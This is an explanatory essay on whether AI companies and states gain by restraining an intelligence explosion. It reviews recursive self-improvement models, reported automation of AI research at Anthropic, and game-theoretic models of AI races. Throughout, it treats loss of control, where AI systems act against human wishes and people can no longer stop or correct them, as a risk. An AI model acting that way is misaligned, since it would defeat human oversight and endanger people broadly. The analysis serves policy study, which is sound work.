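# Do companies and states have an interest in avoiding an intelligence explosion?

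## What would be restrained, and whose interest is in question

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress fit into months or less. Nobody has started one, and researchers disagree about whether anybody can. But the leading AI companies aim to hand their own research over to AI, which is where such a loop would begin, and their governments can speed them up, slow them down or leave them alone. Both companies and governments could choose restraint, which means developing AI more slowly than they are able to. Most of the public debate is about whether restraint would be good for the world. Whether it would be good for the company or state that chooses it is a separate question, and answering it requires understanding how the loop is supposed to work, how close it is, and what that company or state would give up.

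### How the loop would work

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in the mid-1960s. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can, and an explosion would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

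Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve AI software, chip technology or chip production. The two chip loops are slower because they depend on factories. A company can use better software in the next round of research almost as soon as it exists, so most of the current debate concerns software alone.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group of 22 includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They first estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. Unlike a human researcher, an AI system can be copied, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes),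 and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that would take a person an eight-hour day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, but even the low end is 2 million, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ now. The calculation assumes an AI system that matches an expert and needs no more computing power to run than today's systems.

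The second half of the mechanism is that this workforce builds a better workforce. Here the authors borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the field advances. While people do the research, E grows slowly. Once AI does all of it, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). So progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

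Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r is the average of those values and software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now. The data are weak evidence, though. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. Computing power was also growing fast in the years the data cover, so the method may attribute some hardware gains to software. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which biases them downward.

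The best-documented brake is the one β represents, which is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved; by the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept doubling hardware capacity every two years only by adding people and money. But progress did continue because labour grew, and copies of an AI system are labour that can grow very quickly. The dispute therefore depends on the size of r, and showing that ideas get harder to find is not enough to settle it.

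Thorstad has a better argument about duration, which is that fast growth often stops. A 1960 model had world population reaching infinity in 2026, but later projections have it leveling off at around 11 billion. However, he is arguing against the claim that machines will end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A self-improvement loop that ran ten times as fast as today for two years and then petered out would be consistent with most of his case, and it would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense used by the people who now worry about one.

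Computing power might limit progress sooner. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and in a software-only loop the stock of chips barely grows. Chan and colleagues concede that if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Computing power would be less of an obstacle if small experiments predicted large results well enough, but nobody yet knows whether they do. There is even less evidence about tasks that resist automation. A few jobs that only people can do might hold up everything else, or fast automation elsewhere might make up for them.

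A large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of AI improvement the generation time, and he proves that if it stays above some fixed minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much each cycle adds. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential. The result matters for restraint because people could, in principle, decide to control the generation time.

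### Where automated AI research stands

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reports that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the Chan paper. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

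None of this directly measures how much faster research goes, because code is only part of the job. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used that figure to estimate that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and supposing the code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic also surveyed its staff for its February risk report, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey proved little because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly well before it is fully automated.

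METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to the report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, but concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

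This is the best evidence so far, and outsiders can check very little of it. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The measured speed-up also depends on models that the public has never used. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in the spring and no change in the underlying rate.

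In the report, Anthropic staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate deserves more attention than it got. If it is even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity does not show up in benchmark results, which scarce computing power and diminishing returns would explain. If it is wrong, it is another example of the problem with surveys that METR complained about in May.

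The sceptics mostly grant that AI speeds up research, but they doubt that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's report has since made that claim out of date for at least one company. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument Noah Smith summarises on his blog Noahpinion, accept that progress has accelerated but show that each further advance costs more in research spending. Their model implies that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. Tom Cunningham and co-authors ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. According to Chan and colleagues' account of the analysis, the gains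 have not reached that threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close.

So METR and the sceptics could both be right. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research, but keeping it doubled then takes ever better AI and ever larger budgets. That would be a striking acceleration but not an explosion. A speed-up can also come from a single new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR considered a similar explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic and thought it might explain why the speed-up began, but not why it lasted a year. Measuring whether the factor by which AI speeds up research keeps rising when spending does not would settle the matter, but nobody has published that measurement.

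OpenAI is working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research with no human involved will exist by the end of 2028 (Lermen 2026). The range of opinion matters more than any one date when judging an actor's interest, because a company or state that gives an explosion even a one-in-five chance has to weigh it. The problem remains even if the feedback loop dies out. Smith observes that steady progress at the current rate would also produce AI that surpasses people in most domains within fairly few years.

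### What an actor could hold back from

"Slowing down" could mean any of several kinds of restraint, and a company would give up very different amounts under each. It could hold back from using the AI it already has, which would lose revenue immediately and do almost nothing to prevent an explosion, since the systems already exist. It could hold back from training stronger models, which would delay the next generation and put future sales at risk if customers can switch to a rival. Or it could go on selling and training but refuse to automate its research fully, keeping people in charge of what to try next and whether to trust the result. This last option bears most directly on the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It may also require the least sacrifice at the moment, because on METR's account the systems could not yet do the most important work alone, but the company would give up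 more as they become able to. It is also the hardest option for outsiders to observe, because companies use new systems internally first and could automate a good deal of research without anyone outside noticing.

Restraint also comes in degrees. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, for example by limiting how much capability may rise in a month or setting a minimum interval between generations of AI systems. A pause temporarily stops a particular activity, such as a training run, and the actor that paused can usually resume when it likes. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop to developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work) until set conditions are met, so no single actor can lift it alone. A company can pace or pause by itself, but a moratorium needs governments, or at least an enforced agreement.

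Smith thinks pacing is close to useless against an explosion. He says that halving the speed of progress would only move the threshold from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, in his view, and he does not believe that anyone could bring one about. His arithmetic is fair, but he counts only the time before the threshold. Pacing could also apply inside the loop, where Ord's result suggests that a minimum generation time changes the shape of the curve as well as its date. Decisions also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course. Smith's objection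 does hold against anyone who expects a modest slowdown to make an explosion safe without saying what people would do with the extra months.

### The actors, and what "in its interest" means

A frontrunner is an actor that is ahead in capability, and a laggard is one that is behind. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the leading companies, followed by a larger number of American and Chinese developers. A company's interest is first the value and survival of the business, but the people who run it also have their own aims, and they would be among the victims if they lost control of their systems. A frontrunner that slows down risks losing its lead. A laggard has less to lose by slowing down, and may gain a good deal if the frontrunner slows down and it does not.

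The United States hosts most of the leading companies, and China is its main rival. Both governments have an interest in security against the other, prosperity, and keeping authority at home, including over companies that might come to control something more powerful than the state does. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to threaten or take action beforehand. They also expect an explosion to bring medical cures and new technologies years or decades sooner, so a government that holds back gives up earlier access to them. Most other states have no company at the frontier and can't start an explosion themselves. Their main interest is in avoiding harm from one that somebody else starts and not ending up at the mercy of whoever wins, though the few that make essential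 chip equipment or components have some leverage.

An actor's interest is what would in fact serve these aims. The actor may be wrong about the risks, and may not say what it believes about them.

### When the best choice depends on the rival

Each actor's result depends on what others do, so this section uses terms from game theory. The examples involve two rivals, A and B, which each either hold back or race. Racing means developing as fast as possible and accepting more risk in order to stay ahead or catch up. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither rival would gain by changing only its own choice. The tables rank each actor's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's result listed first.

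In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the other side does:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, used this logic in 1993 to argue that forbidding advances in automation merely ensures that someone else gets them first.

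Change one preference and the game is different. In a trust dilemma each side likes joint restraint best of all, because winning a dangerous race is worth less to it than nobody running one:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are now two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If the numbers measure strength of preference as well as order, A does better by holding back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Promises and inspections can therefore lead both sides to hold back, while in the prisoner's dilemma a rival's honest promise only makes racing more tempting. GovAI's call for agreements to pace progress "without fear of falling behind" makes the most sense for a trust dilemma, where each side races only because it fears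 the other will.

Both tables include only A and B. If racing raises the chance of a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them, most of the expected harm falls on people who own no shares in the company and live outside the country that raced. Economists call such a cost an externality. Because of it, two rivals who are both content with the result may still have chosen badly for everyone else. An actor has aligned incentives when the choice that is best for it is also the safest for society (this is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems). How often that happens depends largely on the size of the externality.

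Judging a particular actor's interest starts with its payoffs, since swapping a 3 and a 4 is enough to turn one dilemma into the other. The order of the payoffs has to be estimated from what the actor stands to win or lose, which differs between a state and a company, and between a frontrunner and a laggard. The next step is to identify who would benefit from restraint, because an actor that gains from a general slowdown has a reason to recommend one whether or not the danger is real. These judgments can then be checked against the actor's conduct, including the money it spent, the training runs it stopped, and the agreements it kept when they became disadvantageous. The last step is to identify what would change the answer, such as a new rule, a way of verifying what rivals do, or better evidence about r.

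## Setting out the payoffs of two rivals

The tables in the last section took the ranking of outcomes as given. Real rivals' rankings depend on what winning is worth to them, how bad a loss of control would be, and how much speed they can gain by taking risks. A few small models derive the ranking from these quantities. The models are crude, but anyone with a calculator can change the inputs and see which matter.

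### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and some of the later models extend theirs. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its enmity towards the others, which ranges from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

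Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it dislikes losing. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but with five evenly matched teams it builds the AI only one time in five, so it gives the extra danger only a fifth of its full weight. The two effects balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With enmity and μ both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

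If the enmity is halved, both teams choose complete safety. Doubling μ has the same effect, because skill then decides the race and skimping on safety does little to help a team win.

Knowing about capabilities raises the risk of disaster, which surprised the modellers. Whether each team knows only its own capability or every team's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain, and a narrow lead allows almost none. The ranking of the information cases changes at lower enmity. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk by the formulas is zero if no team knows any capabilities, 56% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public.

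Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model, so that the stronger side no longer wins for certain. In their version, the race is less dangerous when rivals can see each other's progress than when they hide it, except where a small lead all but decides the outcome. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, which usually outweighs the harm done when rivals discover that they are close.

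### A race that can end worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, a team with an enmity of 1 fears a disaster no more than defeat. This leaves out the main reason a state might hold back, which is that losing control of superintelligence could be far worse than coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that possibility. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The conclusion that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest therefore supports their employer's position. But the paper gives all its formulas, so readers can check how the conclusion depends on the inputs.

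Two states each choose to race or to hold back. Four quantities describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead. It is zero for equal rivals.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win counts as 1 and a safe defeat as 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states pay it, whoever caused it, and it can be much larger than 1.
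- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead.

A state that holds back has a safety level s of 1, so if it wins, it wins safely. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of a loss of control if it wins. In exchange, racing alone works like an extra 0.15 of capability. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

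P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ is better read as the role of luck.

The expected payoff of a state is

EU = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. The first bracket is what the state gets if it wins, which is the prize with probability s and the cost C otherwise. The second bracket is what it gets if the rival wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk.

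From this, Roussel and colleagues derive the values of C at which a state switches from racing to holding back. Each state has one threshold for a rival that holds back and another for a rival that races, which makes four in all:

Rival holds back: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−k)) × Q − 1

Rival races: C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^k − 1) × Q − 1

Here k is (1 − s)/σ, and Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Above its threshold, a state does better by holding back. (One intermediate line of the published derivation has a sign error, which does not carry over to the final formulas.)

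### Equal rivals

Take two equal rivals, A and B, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If B holds back and A races, A raises its chance of winning from 50% to 81.8%, a gain of 0.318. But if A wins, it now has a 15% chance of losing the prize and suffering the further loss C, so racing also brings an expected loss of 0.818 × 0.15 × (1 + C). The loss equals the gain when C is about 1.59. If C is lower, A races even though B does not.

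If B races, holding back lowers A's chance of winning from 50% to 18.2%, and the only benefit to A is safety in the cases where it still wins. Because those cases are few, holding back is better for A only if C is above about 8.86.

The formula gives the following payoffs for A at three values of C:

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
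| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| A holds back alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

At C = 1, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 5, they form a trust dilemma, which is how *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the real contest between states. At C = 10, A does better by holding back whatever B does, although the difference is tiny if B races.

The trust dilemma covers values of C from 1.59 to 8.86, and the trust required varies greatly within that range. At C = 2, A should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 79% chance that B will do the same. At C = 5, a 20% chance is enough. So of two governments in a trust dilemma, one could need strict inspections and the other only a plausible promise.

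### A frontrunner and a laggard

Now let one state lead by 0.2. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time. If the laggard races and the frontrunner does not, the frontrunner still wins 62% of the time. The table shows which situation arises at each value of C, for equal rivals and for rivals 0.2 apart, and for two sizes of the winner's advantage:

| | Equal, W = 1 | Equal, W = 0.7 | Gap of 0.2, W = 1 | Gap of 0.2, W = 0.7 |
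|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.59 | below 0.81 | below 1.35 | below 0.65 |
| Trust dilemma | 1.59 to 8.86 | 0.81 to 5.91 | never | never |
| Frontrunner holds back, laggard races | never | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | 0.65 to 2.19 |
| Both hold back | above 8.86 | above 5.91 | above 3.56 | above 2.19 |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony.

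With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would hold back at any positive C if it could count on the laggard to do the same, since racing adds little to the lead it already has. When C is below 1.35, it races only because the laggard will. The laggard is the one that has to be persuaded, since at C = 2 its expected payoff is 0.21 if it races against a restrained frontrunner and 0.12 if both hold back. When only the laggard races, the frontrunner gets 0.51, which is less than the 0.88 it would get if both held back but more than the 0.45 it would get by racing too. The frontrunner's restraint also lowers the chance of a loss of control from 15% to under 6%, because the danger then arises only if the laggard wins.

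Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar view of laggards with a quite different model, in which knowledge grows over time and each side decides when to deploy a risky technology. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is closer to the leader cuts corners for a chance at the advantage. The gap of 0.2 fits the second case, because the laggard will probably lose if both sides are careful but can triple its chances by cutting corners.

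The trust dilemma has also disappeared. A frontrunner with a comfortable lead can hold back without any assurance from its rival, and the laggard can then expect it to do so. If C is high enough that the laggard prefers to hold back against a restrained frontrunner, both hold back. By the threshold formulas, at these settings, this happens once the gap exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the head start gained by racing. In this model, then, a lead can take the place of trust, which is roughly the argument that governments rely on when they want to stay ahead so that they can be careful.

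Restraint is easier in every case when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 cuts each threshold's distance from −1 by 30%. Equal rivals then stop racing at C = 0.81, where a loss of control is less bad than a safe win is good. A state could lower W by sharing the benefits of its AI or by committing not to use a lead against the loser. How close W is to 1 for actual governments would have to be estimated.

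Luck has a similar effect. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing alone raises an equal rival's chance of winning to 68% rather than 82%. With W = 1, the trust dilemma then runs from 0.76 to 2.16, and above 2.16 equal rivals hold back whatever the other does. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead tends to decide them. An intelligence explosion could make a race more like this if a slight lead in automating research grows into a large one before a rival can respond.

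### What changes when the assumptions do

The 15% risk is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this size, and they note that median forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5%. The 15% cannot be calculated from these figures, which also cover the whole transition to superintelligence, whereas the 15% in the model stands for only the extra risk from racing. If racing gave the same speed at a 5% risk, equal rivals with W = 1 would race up to C = 6.8 instead of 1.59. At a 30% risk, they would race only up to C = 0.3.

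The model also assumes that the risk a racer takes equals the head start it gains, so changing the 15% changes the speed too. With 5% for both, the trust dilemma for equal rivals runs from 2.9 to 5.2, and with 30% for both it runs from 0.6 to 21. A shortcut that is both more dangerous and faster makes joint restraint easier to sustain and unilateral restraint much harder. Nobody knows how risk and speed are related in practice, and some precautions may take hardly any time.

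A deeper problem is that states that hold back in this model are still trying to build superintelligence, only carefully, which is closer to pacing than to the moratorium in the paper's subtitle. When both hold back, one of them still builds it safely, which is why joint restraint is worth 0.5 to each of two equal rivals. A state that holds back alone still has an 18% chance of winning.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models an actual halt. If both sides stop, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. If only one side stops, the other is certain to win the race, though it may lose control of what it builds. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and shows that the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes a threshold. That threshold is 1% if catastrophe is 99 times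 as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 15% if it is about 5.7 times as bad.

This threshold is not directly comparable with Roussel and colleagues' 1.59, because the post measures outcomes against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, while they measure C against a safe defeat. On their scale, the post's threshold is 2.33. So a real moratorium is harder to sustain than in their model, because a state that breaks it faces no competition and is certain to win. The threshold also depends heavily on how much a state values the present world. A state that considers a world without superintelligence no better than a safe defeat would break the moratorium at any C below 5.67. One that values the present at 0.8 of a safe win would keep to it once C passes 0.33, provided that its rival did the same. A state that is satisfied with its current position therefore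 has more reason to accept a moratorium than one that hopes AI will change its position.

If restraint means halting completely, a state never gains by holding back while its rival races. The rival's AI carries the same 15% risk whether or not anyone competes with it, so a state that halts gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk. This rules out two of the four situations in the table: the one where the frontrunner holds back while the laggard races, and the one where each state holds back whatever the other does. Even a state in the lead now has no interest in halting unless it trusts its rival to halt too.

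In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach the same conclusion about unilateral restraint without assuming that restraint means halting development. In their model, both countries always continue development, at either a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both face the full expected harm from the added danger. Since one accelerating country is enough to create the whole danger, the other might as well accelerate too.

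Whether that assumption is fair depends on how a second racer affects the danger. If the loser's system could also escape control, a country that stayed out would reduce the total danger, so restraint by one country would again have some value. The LessWrong post's author accepts this in reply to a reader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more, because each side then leaves some of the safety work to the other. The results differ because a second project can add to the danger in the first case, while in the second it shares responsibility for a common level of safety.

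In all three models, joint restraint can last when the extra damage a state should expect from racing exceeds its expected gain, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning would add. Abraham and colleagues write the gain as (0.5 − x)(A − B) and the expected damage as c, where x is the chance that a country at normal pace beats an accelerating rival, and A and B are the values of coming first and second. If c is smaller than the gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is larger, they are in a trust dilemma. With A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.182, the gain is 0.318, the same as for equal rivals in Roussel and colleagues' example.

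That conclusion is therefore much safer than the particular thresholds. Reducing the winner's advantage helps in nearly as many cases. But if restraint means that nobody builds, the loser's fate no longer affects a state's decision to break a moratorium, because the state is comparing victory with the present. Treating losers well would then do less for a moratorium than for an agreement on pacing.

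### Repeated choices, divided governments and mistaken beliefs

Each of these games is played once, but governments can revise their policy every year. Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which two countries choose again each round until one succeeds, and collect the returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if a steady pace yields higher interim returns than acceleration, and if success in any one round is unlikely. If acceleration yields more in the interim as well as at the end, repetition makes restraint harder.

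Repetition also lets each country hold back as long as the other does and threaten to race forever after a single breach. The threat deters cheating only if the countries value future rounds and can detect a breach. It weakens when success looks close, because few rounds remain, and that is when a breach would matter most. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. In his models of the United States and China, repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do sudden new weapons and the option of striking first. He finds that cooperation could become possible only when the models include existential risk that accumulates over time.

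The models also treat a state as a single decision-maker facing one rival. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces an election every four years and may put staying in power ahead of the country's later interests. A state can therefore race even when restraint is in its interest, so its conduct is imperfect evidence of its payoffs. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for restraint, as in the 2013 model.

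Finally, each state acts on its own estimate of C, and the two estimates may differ. Suppose that equal rivals have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and that one government estimates C at 1 while the other estimates it at 5. The first races whatever its rival does. The second, knowing this, does better by racing too, because its estimate is below 8.86. So the less worried government decides the outcome for both. If restraint means a complete halt, the more worried government would not stop alone, however high its estimate of C.

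Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes. But a general rise in concern may not change the outcome if one of the two governments doesn't share it. Even two worried governments can keep racing if neither knows that the other is worried, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize common knowledge of the risks and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

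## Estimating what a state would gain or lose by racing

A government deciding whether to race has to compare four outcomes: winning, losing to a rival, losing control of superintelligence, and nobody building it. The values it assigns to them are guesses, but a few simple calculations show what it would have to believe for racing to make sense.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons, and warned that the free world's survival would be at stake. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans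 at every kind of cognitive work.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out what supporters of racing have to believe. They must believe that AGI is feasible soon, and that a state controlling it while rivals do not would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could dominate all rivals. They must also believe that their country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or likely to start. If all this is true, a state that holds back alone only lets somebody else build superintelligence, possibly an authoritarian government that would use it to make its rule permanent.

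Critics of a ban doubt that an agreement could solve this problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that armed forces want the same capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt under a moratorium. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a commentator who claims that the winner takes all and that there is no way to pause.

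Racing can even look like the safer policy. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to do extra safety work during the intelligence explosion. Safety researchers also need advanced systems to study, and future systems may do much of the research, so slower progress in AI might mean slower progress in safety. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure who is ahead, is more dangerous than the race itself, according to Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute that commissioned the essays with RAND. If it is, states have some reason to get through that period quickly.

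Katzke and Futerman oppose racing but concede that it can be rational, even for a government that takes extinction seriously. In their example, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it, and so a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it does not build superintelligence, it sees a 20% chance that China will. They assume that a state concerned above all with survival regards being at China's mercy as no better than extinction, so the United States builds superintelligence because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% one.

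The example depends heavily on treating defeat and extinction as equally bad. Suppose instead that defeat is less bad, that a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk of extinction, and that neither a safe American success nor a world without superintelligence counts as a loss. The case for racing then grows stronger as China becomes more likely to build superintelligence. If the chance is 20%, the United States should build first only if defeat is at least 44% as bad as extinction. If the chance is 50%, the threshold falls to 11%. If China is certain to build superintelligence, any preference for victory over defeat is enough to justify building first.

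### Would the rival race anyway?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little sign that China is racing now. At least in public, China does not talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which Rendall and colleagues compare with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats because they had a stake in confrontation.

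In *The Suicide Region*, Tan instead describes a contest in which the United States and China each try to move first. Tan uses this to explain why both are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, even though the standard theory of investment says that great uncertainty is a reason to wait. But a country can invest heavily in AI for ordinary economic reasons, so rising investment is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

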